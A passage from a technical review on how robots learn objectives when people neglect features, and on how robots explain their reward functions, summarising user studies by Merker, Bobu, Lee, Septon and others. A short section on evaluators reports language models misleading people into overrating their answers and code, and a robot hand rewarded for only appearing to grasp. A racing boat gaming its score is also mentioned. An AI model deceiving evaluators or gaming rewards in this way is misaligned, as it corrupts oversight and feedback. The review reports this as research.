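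In the coffee cup example, a demonstrator passes a laptop at varying distances. Distance to the laptop is one of the robot's features, so unlike a passenger who overlooks braking, the robot can measure it in every demonstration, whether or not the person was thinking about it.

### Not caring and not attending

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that people usually choose trajectories with a high reward, and use a single number β for how reliably they do so. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, she always chooses the best trajectory. Merker and colleagues replace this with a separate number for each feature, its per-feature rationality. The probability that the person demonstrates trajectory τ is then

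P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is the weight she gives it, and βᵢ is how consistently her teaching reflects it.

The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so the robot can't infer either number separately from them. Suppose two routes are identical except that one passes a unit further from the laptop. The person takes the more distant route 73% of the time if distance has a weight of 2 and a rationality of 0.5, or a weight of 0.5 and a rationality of 2. If either number is zero, she takes each route half the time. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop therefore gives the same demonstrations as someone who cares a great deal but isn't thinking about it.

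The robot can still learn the trade-offs if a single β scales every weight equally, but not if each feature has its own β. Suppose the person gives equal weight to the laptop and to keeping the cup upright, but her demonstrations reflect the cup ten times as consistently. A robot that assumes a single β will infer that the cup matters ten times as much to her, and more demonstrations of the same kind will make it more certain.

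A low βᵢ can have causes other than carelessness. Merker and colleagues point out that the person may have too much to control at once, or that the training scenes may give her no chance to show what she wants, for example if an obstacle is always at the edge of the workspace.

### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup travels 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 cm above the table, and passes 10, 35, 20, 50 and 15 cm from the laptop. The variance is 0.5 for height and 267.5 for distance to the laptop, which suggests the person was controlling the height and not the distance.

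The raw variances are not enough to tell whether a person ignored a feature, because a feature can vary for other reasons. If each demonstration starts and ends somewhere different, even a careful person will pass the laptop at different distances. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who optimise every possible subset of the features and ignore the rest. They repeatedly draw ten trajectories from each simulated demonstrator and record the variances. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one from demonstrators who optimise it and one from those who ignore it.

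The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected. With four features there are 16 sets, including the empty one. For each set, it multiplies the set's prior probability by the probability of each observed variance, taken from the reference distribution that the set implies. It picks the most probable set. For instance, if the observed variance in distance to the laptop is four times as probable when the person neglects that feature as when they attend to it, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected it is 80%.

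Irrelevant features also vary widely, because nobody is controlling them, so the variance test can't distinguish features a person doesn't care about from ones they overlooked. The researchers rely largely on a language model, GPT-5.2, to make this distinction and avoid pointless questions. They prompt it to judge whether a typical person would expect ignoring each feature to cause a clearly undesirable outcome, and drop the features for which the answer is no. Because this filter is based on what a typical person wants, a user who doesn't mind how close the cup gets to her old laptop will still be asked about it.

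The variance test can also miss neglected features. If an obstacle never moves from the edge of the workspace, the robot's distance to it may hardly vary, even if the person isn't thinking about it. Someone who reaches across the table the same way out of habit may also pass the laptop at a constant distance. And the calculation treats the variances of different features as independent, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated.

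### Asking for new demonstrations

Once the robot has picked the likely neglected features, it names them in a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks the person for more demonstrations that focus on those features.

The robot shouldn't pool the old and new demonstrations. Suppose distance to the laptop has a true weight of 2, and the person again chooses between two routes that differ by one unit. When she ignores the laptop, she takes the route farther from it half the time. When she attends to it with a rationality of 1, she takes that route 88% of the time. If she ignored the laptop in ten old demonstrations and attended to it in five new ones, she would take the farther route about 63% of the time overall, and a robot that pooled them would infer a weight of only 0.5.

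Merker and colleagues therefore assign low rationality to the neglected features in the old demonstrations and high rationality to the others, then reverse this for the new demonstrations. The robot learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations and about the other features mainly from the old ones.

The request is to focus on the feature, so a person who is indifferent to it has no easy way to reply that it doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

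The researchers tested the method with a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The relevant features were the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The robot learned a better objective with these requests than when it asked about randomly chosen features. When the demonstrator neglected two features, the advantage depended on which two. When the demonstrator neglected only height, the robot did well from the start, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low. The method also did at least as well as random requests after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork.

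As the method assumes, these demonstrators either optimised a feature reliably or ignored it completely. Real people may attend to a feature for half of a movement and then forget it.

### Naming the feature or watching the robot

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real Franka robot arm by hand while it carried a mug. Each person tried three conditions in varying order. In one, the robot gave no guidance. In another, it first carried out the trajectory it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the right one. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a task where the neglected feature was distance to the person, and three for a task where it was distance to the laptop.

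The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned objective improved. An improvement of 1 equals the whole range of true rewards across the test trajectories.

| What participants received | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
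| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |

Naming the feature gave significantly better results than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the advantage was only about 4% of the range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

Participants watching the robot had to work out from its behaviour which feature it was handling badly, and they often picked the wrong one. But nearly all participants who heard the feature's name reported emphasising it. Some participants still liked watching first, because it gave them a concrete path to correct.

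Most of the measured gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the researchers reweighted them only when the robot had named the feature. Without reweighting, the demonstrations in that condition changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, though naming the feature still tended to do better. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

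Merker and colleagues argue that the robot can justify the reweighting only if it has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but the study is a weak test of whether naming a feature helps someone who has overlooked it, because the researchers reminded participants before every condition to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Someone at home who has forgotten about the laptop might forget it again if she receives only a general request.

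Naming a feature also made participants less careful about the others. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation of their average distances to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance. Distance to the person, the named feature, barely changed on average, but its standard deviation across participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues think some participants took the request to mean showing a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. A robot that pooled their demonstrations might infer from this variation that they had neglected the feature again.

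### Asking for comparisons

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again when the robot asks for another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, the robot shows her two trajectories and asks which she prefers. Her answer follows the same model as before, but with only two options.

The standard approach starts from what the robot inferred from the demonstrations and then picks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. But if the person neglected the laptop, the robot may already be fairly confident in a misleading weight, and its early questions go towards correcting this. The follow-up replaces the starting belief with an informed prior, which treats features in three ways:

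- For features that the demonstrations taught well, the robot keeps what it inferred.
- For neglected features, it discards what it inferred and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it starts with weights close to zero, and holds them there more firmly if a language model consistently judges the feature irrelevant.

The robot is now most uncertain about the neglected features, so it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ in them. If it has wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information, and its objective is worse until the answers replace that information.

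The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes with four features each. They tried every combination of one or two neglected features, for a total of 20 cases. On average, the informed prior beat the standard approach by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any single case was 30.8%, after four questions. In that case, a robot was carrying a sharp utensil past a stove, and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at her.

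Pushing the irrelevant features towards zero accounts for only part of the gain. A version that did this but kept the misleading beliefs about neglected features performed better than the standard approach and worse than the full method. The researchers also ran the learned objectives on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected distance to a cat, the arm carried the knife considerably closer to the cat with the standard approach than with the informed prior.

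### Telling people what to compare

The follow-up also adds a message to the questions, such as "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories". In a new user study, 12 people answered questions with and without the message, and with each of the two starting beliefs. In every condition, each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks.

| Starting belief | Message | Standardised gain in reward | Workload (0–100) | Average rank |
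|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Baseline | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed | No | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | Yes | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The standardised gain is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across participants. All three gains are significant, and the informed prior and the message each increased the other's effect. The standardised gain of 5.84 means that the improvement was very consistent across participants, but it could still have been modest. Participants also had little opportunity to differ at the start, because every task began from the same simulated demonstrations.

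The message made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It did not significantly improve how well participants thought the questions covered what the robot needed to learn. Participants' rankings of the four conditions also did not differ significantly.

The study tests how well people answer questions, not whether the robot can find out what they have overlooked. Participants gave no demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features were neglected. The researchers also told participants the four objectives and scored the robot against an objective that they, not the participants, had set.

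Comparing trajectories was physically easier than guiding an arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 among people in the earlier study who had heard the feature named. Overall workload ratings, 17.4 and 24.2, did not differ significantly. These comparisons are rough because the ratings come from different people in different experiments.

### Whether people attend only to what they are told

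When the robot sends the message, it sets the rationality of every feature except the named one to zero, which means it assumes that the person compares the trajectories by that feature alone. This can cause problems whether or not she follows the instruction.

Suppose she follows it. Her answers show that she prefers to keep the cup away from the laptop, but not how much extra tilt she would accept in exchange. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the learned objective improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The robot keeps the length of its weight vector at 1 or less, so as the weight on the named feature grows, the other weights must shrink. For example, suppose the true weights are 0.8 on keeping the cup upright and 0.6 on distance to the laptop. If the robot raises the weight on distance to 0.8, the weight on keeping the cup upright can be at most 0.6. The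 robot then gives distance more weight than keeping the cup upright, which is the reverse of her preference, even though she answered every question correctly.

Now suppose she keeps weighing everything. Trajectory A passes the laptop at a distance of 2 but tilts the cup by 3 units, while trajectory B passes at a distance of 1 with no tilt. Her objective is distance minus tilt, so A scores −1, B scores 1, and she will probably choose B. A robot that assumes she considered only distance treats this as evidence that she wants the cup closer to the laptop. If it initially thought weights of +1 and −1 on distance were equally likely, its belief in the correct weight, +1, falls from 50% to 27%.

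A passenger who overlooks braking makes the same error, except that here the robot is the observer. The way the robot chooses questions doesn't prevent the error, because once the robot assumes that tilt doesn't affect the person's answer, it has no reason to choose trajectories with the same tilt.

People seem to fall between these extremes. In the demonstration study, participants relaxed their control of features that the robot hadn't named, so the instruction shifted their attention. But in the comparison study, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. The researchers suggest that the robot should widen its request as it resolves the neglected features, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

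### When the robot lacks the feature

All of these methods require the robot to represent the neglected feature, but sometimes the person cares about something the robot doesn't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup and whose only feature is the cup's height above the table. A person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. Her pushes also change the cup's height, so a standard learning method treats them as evidence about the height she wants. The robot learns the wrong weight for height, and the arm oscillates.

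Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this, because the robot only considers which of its candidate objectives is correct, not whether any of them is. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β, which they call its situational confidence, together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which makes values of β comparable. If β is low for every candidate, even the best one makes the person's behaviour look almost random, and her reason for it is probably missing from the robot's list.

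They illustrate this with a robot whose features are efficiency, height above the table and distance to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot assigned a high probability to the correct weights and the highest available β. After a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same task, it still found the correct weights, but with a lower β. They then gave it a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which was not one of its features. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

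A robot that receives a push in the middle of a task has to respond quickly, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ sets how much she dislikes effort. Suppose only downward force changes the cup's height. If she pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, the difference in the brackets is 10 − 9 = 1. If she pushes down with the same force but sideways with a force of 4, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so the robot's confidence is 16 times lower. The larger sideways force suggests that she was trying to do something other than lower the cup.

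The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that its known features explain the push. To do so, it compares β with earlier pushes from people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − αp × (features after the push − features before it),

where α sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because these weights are costs. Standard methods always set p to 1. With p close to zero, the robot barely changes its weights, which largely prevents the false learning about height. But it still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, because for that it would have to acquire the missing feature.

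Low confidence doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a clumsy push can look inefficient too. A robot that is missing a feature can also be confident and wrong. If someone presses the arm straight down to keep the cup clear of a low shelf, and the robot's only feature is height, the push will look very efficient and the robot will infer with high confidence that she wants the cup near the table. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for robots with more features, because some combination of them is more likely to fit any single correction. Such a robot might need many varied corrections to rule out every combination.

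The idea of inferring β came from earlier work on robots that predict where pedestrians will walk. Bobu and colleagues applied it to a robot's own objective in a 2018 conference paper, and the 2020 article extends that work to demonstrations. Merker and colleagues start from the same model of the person but give each feature its own β. With a single β, the robot can detect that none of its candidates fits, while separate values let it ask about a particular feature it already has.

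### Evaluators who misjudge what an AI system did

Developers also train language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers, and people can misjudge those answers. Lang and Forré describe an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs.

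Lang and Forré propose interpreting each judgement as a response to what the evaluator believed she saw. In their example, an evaluator fails to detect a vulnerability in code. Suppose she gives working code a weight of 3 and a vulnerability a weight of −5. If the program works, she will rate it 3. A system that already knows her weight on working code, and assumes she saw the vulnerability, will conclude that she gives vulnerabilities no weight. If the system knows she missed it, it will not infer anything from the rating about how she weighs vulnerabilities.

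This case resembles that of the demonstrator who passes close to a laptop, because in both a system can conclude that a person doesn't care about something they only failed to notice. But the remedies for robots don't transfer easily. Merker and colleagues' variance test needs a measurement of every feature in every demonstration. A robot can measure its distance to a laptop, but a system that trains on code would need a reliable way to detect vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré also point out that nobody has an explicit list of the features that evaluators use. Asking an evaluator to focus on security might help if she hadn't thought about it, but not if she had looked for the vulnerability and couldn't find it.

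## Telling people which features matter, and choosing what to show them

A robot that learns from a person has to infer which features she overlooked. Explaining a robot to a person is easier, because its designers know which features and weights they gave it. They can have the robot state these or choose behaviour that reveals them. Both methods leave the robot's objective unchanged and aim to change which features the observer attends to.

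### Listing the features and weights

The most direct way to explain a robot's objective is to show people every feature and its weight. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah describe two shorter forms. One lists only some of the features, so that people can concentrate on the most important ones. The other replaces the features with broader concepts, which may help if there are too many features or if people can't interpret them.

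Even a complete list of features and their weights can mislead people. In Huang's simulated car, closeness has a weight of −64, and no other feature has a weight beyond −1. Closeness is on a different scale from the other features, so its weight can't be compared with theirs. But a passenger who read these numbers would probably conclude that only closeness matters.

Cutting the list to the three largest weights would make things worse, because it would leave out acceleration and turning, which sometimes decide the car's strategy. A designer who has to shorten the list should keep the features that most often change what the car does, whatever their weights. Haug and colleagues' greedy teaching rule would not select these features, because it goes by weight.

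An explanation can also tie the features to a particular decision. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) describe a mobile robot that trades off qualities such as travel time and intrusiveness, which depends on the kinds of areas it drives through. Their contrastive explanations compare the chosen plan with alternatives. For instance, the robot might report that a quicker route exists but would pass private offices. A person can then see which features were in conflict without doing arithmetic with weights.

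Sanneman and Shah also propose ways to test whether people have understood. In one test, people pick the robot's features from a list that includes some it doesn't use, and rank them by importance. The score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person and the robot share, divided by the number that either has.

Suppose the car ranks closeness above delay and delay above braking. That gives three features and three pairwise rankings, or six items. A passenger who names only closeness and delay, in the right order, shares three of the six and scores 0.5. If she adds an aversion to lorries and ranks it last, she still shares only three items, but there are now nine different items across both lists, so her score falls to 0.33. This test penalises extra features, unlike Huang's criterion for simulated observers.

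Sanneman and Shah expected statements to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations to work better in complex ones. They then compared a broad range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022).

### Splitting a decision into its parts

Reward decomposition shows the observer how much the robot expects to gain or lose on each feature for each available action. With only a list of weights, she would have to work out how they apply in a given scene.

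In the lane-change example, the car merged in front because merging behind would have required hard braking. For merging in front, the display would show −2 for closeness. For merging behind, it would show −1 for delay and −3 for braking. A passenger who had thought only about closeness and delay could now see that the car merged in front because of the braking. She would also learn how hard the car would have had to brake to merge behind.

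For a robot that learns by trial and error, designers have to build this in before training. Such a robot usually estimates a single Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. With reward decomposition, the robot learns a separate Q-value for each component of the reward and takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether these two methods help people see what an agent values. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward components, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.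 The analysis included 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man.

Each participant saw either typical moments from an agent's behaviour or decisive ones, where the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. Some watched these as short videos, while others saw still images with bars for the decomposed Q-values. People who saw the bars judged the agents' priorities significantly better in both tasks. Among those who watched videos, decisive moments helped only in Pac-Man. Adding decisive moments to the bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped where two priorities were close:

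| What participants saw | Highway: speeding up over changing lanes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments, video | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| Decisive moments, video | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments, bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments, bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On the highway, the bars raised people's accuracy from below that level to above it. In Pac-Man, even the best groups only came close to it.

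The test also favours the bars, because Septon and colleagues worked out the Pac-Man agents' true priorities partly from their Q-values, which the bars display. A participant could do well just by reading the graph. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. They did not ask anyone to predict what an agent would do next, which a passenger needs to be able to do. Although people did better with the bars than with videos of decisive moments, they were no more confident or satisfied, so a designer can't rely on users to report which explanation taught them more.

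An earlier study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), gave weaker support. In it, 124 people in four groups studied an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is focusing on, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

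### Correcting a feature the person seems to lack

Reward bars show every component, including those the person already understands. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019), the robot works out what the person doesn't understand and mentions only that.

They assume that someone who acts badly is reasoning well from an incomplete objective. For each subset of the true reward components, the robot calculates how the person would act if she knew only those components, and it finds the subset that best matches what she has done. It then simulates what she will do with her current understanding, repeats the simulation with each missing component added in turn, and picks the component that raises the reward most. Its message names the action she is about to take, the failure this will cause and the component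 that explains why.

They tested the method with 26 people, who each worked with a robot arm to fill a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks. No colour could appear twice in a row, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. When someone was about to place a block that would make the grid impossible to finish, the robot interrupted. It warned one group only that the move would lead to failure. It gave a second group the same warning and named the rule that would cause the failure. People who made no such mistakes formed a third group.

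Eight of ten games ended in failure when the robot gave only a warning, compared with two of ten when it also gave the reason. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the sample was 20 people, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Participants also rated the robot significantly more helpful when it gave reasons.

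This is only indirect evidence that the method can repair a missing feature. The participants already knew both rules, which the researchers had explained and checked with practice puzzles. Several who received the bare warning wrote that they had not trusted it, and some said it gave no details about what was wrong with the move. Adding a reason seems to have made the warning credible and pointed out a consequence several moves ahead, rather than introducing something new. The explanation also worked only if people were listening, and one of the two who failed despite it had been too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot was saying.

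The method has two limits that matter for feature mismatch. First, the number of subsets doubles with each added component, from 8 with three components to more than a million with 20. Second, the method looks only for missing components. If a passenger wrongly believes that the car avoids lorries, no subset of the true objective contains her belief, and the car will attribute her mistake to something else. The car would also need to ask for her predictions, because a passenger takes no actions for it to analyse. A more recent algorithm by Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) builds explanations from combinations of true-or-false descriptions of the task.

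### Choosing examples by what the learner expects

Demonstrations don't require the robot and the person to share a vocabulary. But to reveal a feature the person neglects, the robot has to find a situation where that feature changes its behaviour and the person would have expected something else.

Lee and colleagues' 2022 method chooses examples based on what the learner expects. After the delivery robot's first detour around the mud, the learner knows that mud is at least as bad as two steps. To choose the next example, the robot samples several sets of weights that she might still believe and works out which route she would expect under each set.

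Suppose the samples treat crossing mud as equivalent to taking 2.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 extra steps. In a scene where avoiding the mud takes four extra steps, the last three samples predict a detour, but the robot drives straight through, which contradicts them. In another scene, the detour takes only two extra steps. All five samples predict that the robot will take it, and it does, so the learner learns nothing new. The algorithm picks the scene that most reduces the range of weights the learner could still believe, updates its model of her and repeats.

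An older method generated the alternatives by changing one action in the robot's own route and then continuing optimally. This can produce a route that first avoids the mud and later goes through it. No set of weights would lead to such a route, so a viewer is unlikely to have it in mind, and ruling it out teaches her little.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of 216 people, four of whom they excluded. Participants learned about three grid tasks, each with three features, from five to seven demonstrations per task. They then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts per task. The researchers graded each layout's difficulty by how many of a learner's likely beliefs would lead to the right answer. Accuracy fell as the graded difficulty rose, from 86% on easy layouts to 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones.

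| How the researchers chose the examples | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| By one-action changes to the robot's route | 90% correct | 37% correct |
| By the routes a learner would expect | 83% | 44% |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the one on hard tests was only barely so (p = 0.048), and the methods did not differ overall. People also found the examples more demanding when they were chosen based on what people were likely to expect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what learners expected. An example that contradicts most of a learner's beliefs is informative in theory, but the learner still has to work out what to believe instead.

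### Introducing features gradually

The robot can ease this burden by teaching a few features at a time. In the delivery task, it can begin with examples that involve only mud and steps, then move on to battery charging and steps, and finally to all three. It can't start with one feature alone, because behaviour reveals only the ratio of one weight to another.

Lee and colleagues tested this in the same study and found no overall effect, perhaps because there were only three features to introduce. But results on the easy tests differed with how the examples were chosen. Among people who saw examples chosen by their likely expectations, those who met the features gradually got 91% of the easy tests right, and those who met them all at once got 75%. With the older method, the figures were 88% and 91%. So the poor results on easy tests came from people who saw surprising examples with all the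 features from the start. This was one of many comparisons, and participants rated the gradual version of the new method as the most effortful of all four, so the result is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding.

Lee (2024) reports in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* that people did better on hard tests after seeing demonstrations designed to be visually simple and similar to one another. For example, the robot and its package can stay in the same place from one demonstration to the next while a single patch of mud appears and changes the best route. This should work particularly well for a feature people neglect, since they have only one change to notice. Lee also found that people gave the lowest informativeness ratings to the demonstrations that were most informative by the IRL measure.

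In both their 2022 and 2024 studies, Lee and colleagues told participants which features the robot used before showing them any behaviour, so participants only had to learn the weights from the demonstrations. The studies therefore don't show that examples can alert someone to a feature she has overlooked.

### Testing between lessons

A fixed sequence of examples can move on before the learner is ready. In 2024, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they got it wrong. The third group did the same, but after a mistake they also saw a new demonstration aimed at that mistake and took more tests until they got one right. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests.

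Average regret on the final tests was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full treatment. Only the difference between demonstrations alone and the full treatment was significant, and it came mostly from the harder of the two tasks, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In that task, people who received tests without further demonstrations rated the teaching as less usable than people who received no tests did. Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Ratings of how well people understood the robot did not differ between the groups.

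Narayan tried to help people learn more from the tests by having some learners explain their answers and others correct a wrong route. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in earlier data, such as treating mud as less than twice as bad as a step. With only 39 participants, neither exercise had a significant effect on test scores, immediately or a day later. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly described features and their trade-offs, so a teacher could use such explanations to find out which features a learner has left out.

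The teacher could not tell this from a test score alone. If the teacher responds to each mistake by showing another scene where the right answer depends on braking, a passenger who overlooks braking will only become more confident in her wrong trade-off.

### Comparing words with examples

A statement can name a feature that no available behaviour isolates. If braking always rises in proportion to delay in the traffic a passenger sees, she can mistake the car's penalty on braking for a penalty on delay, and no choice of examples from that traffic can correct her. Telling her that the car penalises braking can correct her, and she will need that correction if the car later drives somewhere with different traffic.

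Words are also less ambiguous about which feature is at issue, as Merker and colleagues found when people corrected a robot arm.

Examples are better at showing how the trade-offs affect what the robot does. Suppose a passenger knows that closeness, delay and braking each have a weight of 1. In the lane change, merging in front has a penalty of 2, and merging behind has a penalty of 1 plus the braking. If she guesses that merging behind needs only 0.5 units of braking, she expects the car to merge behind, for a total penalty of 1.5. It actually needs 3 units, so the car merges in front. She mispredicts the car despite knowing every weight, because she misjudged the braking. Experience with the car could correct her judgement if she can feel or see how hard it brakes.

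Some behaviour is hard to predict from any statement of the objective. In *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, Lee mentions a simulated racing boat that learned to maximise its game score by circling through the same targets instead of finishing the race quickly. A person who knew the boat was maximising its score would probably still have expected it to race, but a short clip would have shown her what it did.

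A robot that uses examples to draw attention to one feature still has to show its other strategies. Huang, Held and colleagues argued in an early version of their work, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that a teacher needs both a good model of the learner and examples that cover the robot's strategies.

Telling and showing have complementary strengths, so it makes sense to combine them. A robot could say that it avoids hard braking, then show one scene where this preference changes its choice and a similar scene where it doesn't. According to Lee and colleagues, the 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany its numerical reward function. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) also study this combination in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*. Septon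 and colleagues found that adding well-chosen moments to reward bars helped little overall, but participants in that condition saw still images, so they did not see how the agent's choices played out.

### Too many features to keep in mind

Sanneman and Shah warn that people may struggle to reason about many features at once, and Narayan cites earlier work in which numerical rewards overwhelmed people. The usual remedies are to list fewer features, introduce them gradually or mention only the one the person lacks. All three depend on choosing the right features. A shorter list can omit the feature that decides the next manoeuvre, and the robot can be wrong about which feature a person lacks.

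A fuller explanation isn't necessarily harder to take in. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) compared several ways of describing a robot's route across a grid. One listed every move, while another picked out the critical moves and gave reasons for them, such as that a move led to the shortest path. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the version that combined all the elements they were testing did not improve understanding, but people processed it much faster than the plain list of moves. Detail seems to tire people when it doesn't help them explain anything.

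### Names that mean different things

A passenger may take a feature's name to mean something other than what the robot measures. Lee and colleagues give aggressiveness in driving as an example of a feature that is hard to define. Even with distance, which seems simpler, a passenger who thinks in plain metres will mispredict Huang's car, because its penalty is stretched. People who agree on the measurement can still disagree about the goal, as Merker and colleagues' participants apparently did when the robot asked about its distance to a person.

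Pairing a feature's name with an example can help. The robot could show two clips that differ only in that feature, say which it prefers, and then ask the person which of two new clips it would prefer. If she chooses wrongly, she has not understood which feature the name refers to. This takes time for each feature, and it works only if the person can perceive the difference.

### When the policy departs from the stated objective

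A large reward for something doesn't mean the agent will spend its time pursuing it. In the Pac-Man experiment, the agents received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for each blue ghost. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who read the list of rewards would probably have put ghosts first, because the list, though accurate, didn't show how often each reward was available.

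Because training is imperfect, a learned policy can also fail to optimise the objective its designers gave it. For example, a car with a penalty on hard braking may still brake late in traffic that was rare in its training. Someone who understands the stated objective perfectly will then still predict the car's behaviour incorrectly.

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is more faithful than saliency maps. A saliency map is calculated after training and may not reflect how the agent decides, whereas the bars in reward decomposition show the Q-values that the agent adds up to choose its actions. These Q-values are learned estimates, so they can still be wrong. For example, the agent might estimate that a car will brake gently when it will have to brake hard.

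Demonstrations show what the policy does, whether or not it matches the objective. But the algorithms that choose them assume that the robot behaves optimally, and so does a viewer who reasons by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If she watches a badly trained car brake late, she may conclude that its reward gives little weight to avoiding hard braking. She would be wrong about the objective its designers wrote, but her conclusion may predict the car's behaviour better than that objective does. Before designers present a set of weights as an explanation, they can compare the behaviour those weights favour with what the policy does in the same scenes.

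## Building objectives from features people recognise

Explanations and demonstrations are meant to bring the features a person attends to closer to the robot's. Designers can also build the robot's objective from features that people already use. Most engineers who do this want the robot to learn what a person wants, and few study whether that person can predict what the robot will do. But the two aims overlap, because people have a better chance of inferring an objective if they recognise its features.

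### Two representations of one scene

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and stated the problem formally. A person and a robot share a situation s, but neither perceives all of it. She observes o_H through her senses, and the robot observes o_R through its sensors. She judges behaviour by a representation φ_H(o_H), which keeps only the aspects that matter to her. The robot uses its own representation, φ_R(o_R). Most learning methods interpret her demonstrations as if she had used φ_R rather than φ_H.

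The review scores the match between the two representations as

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × dim(φ_R).

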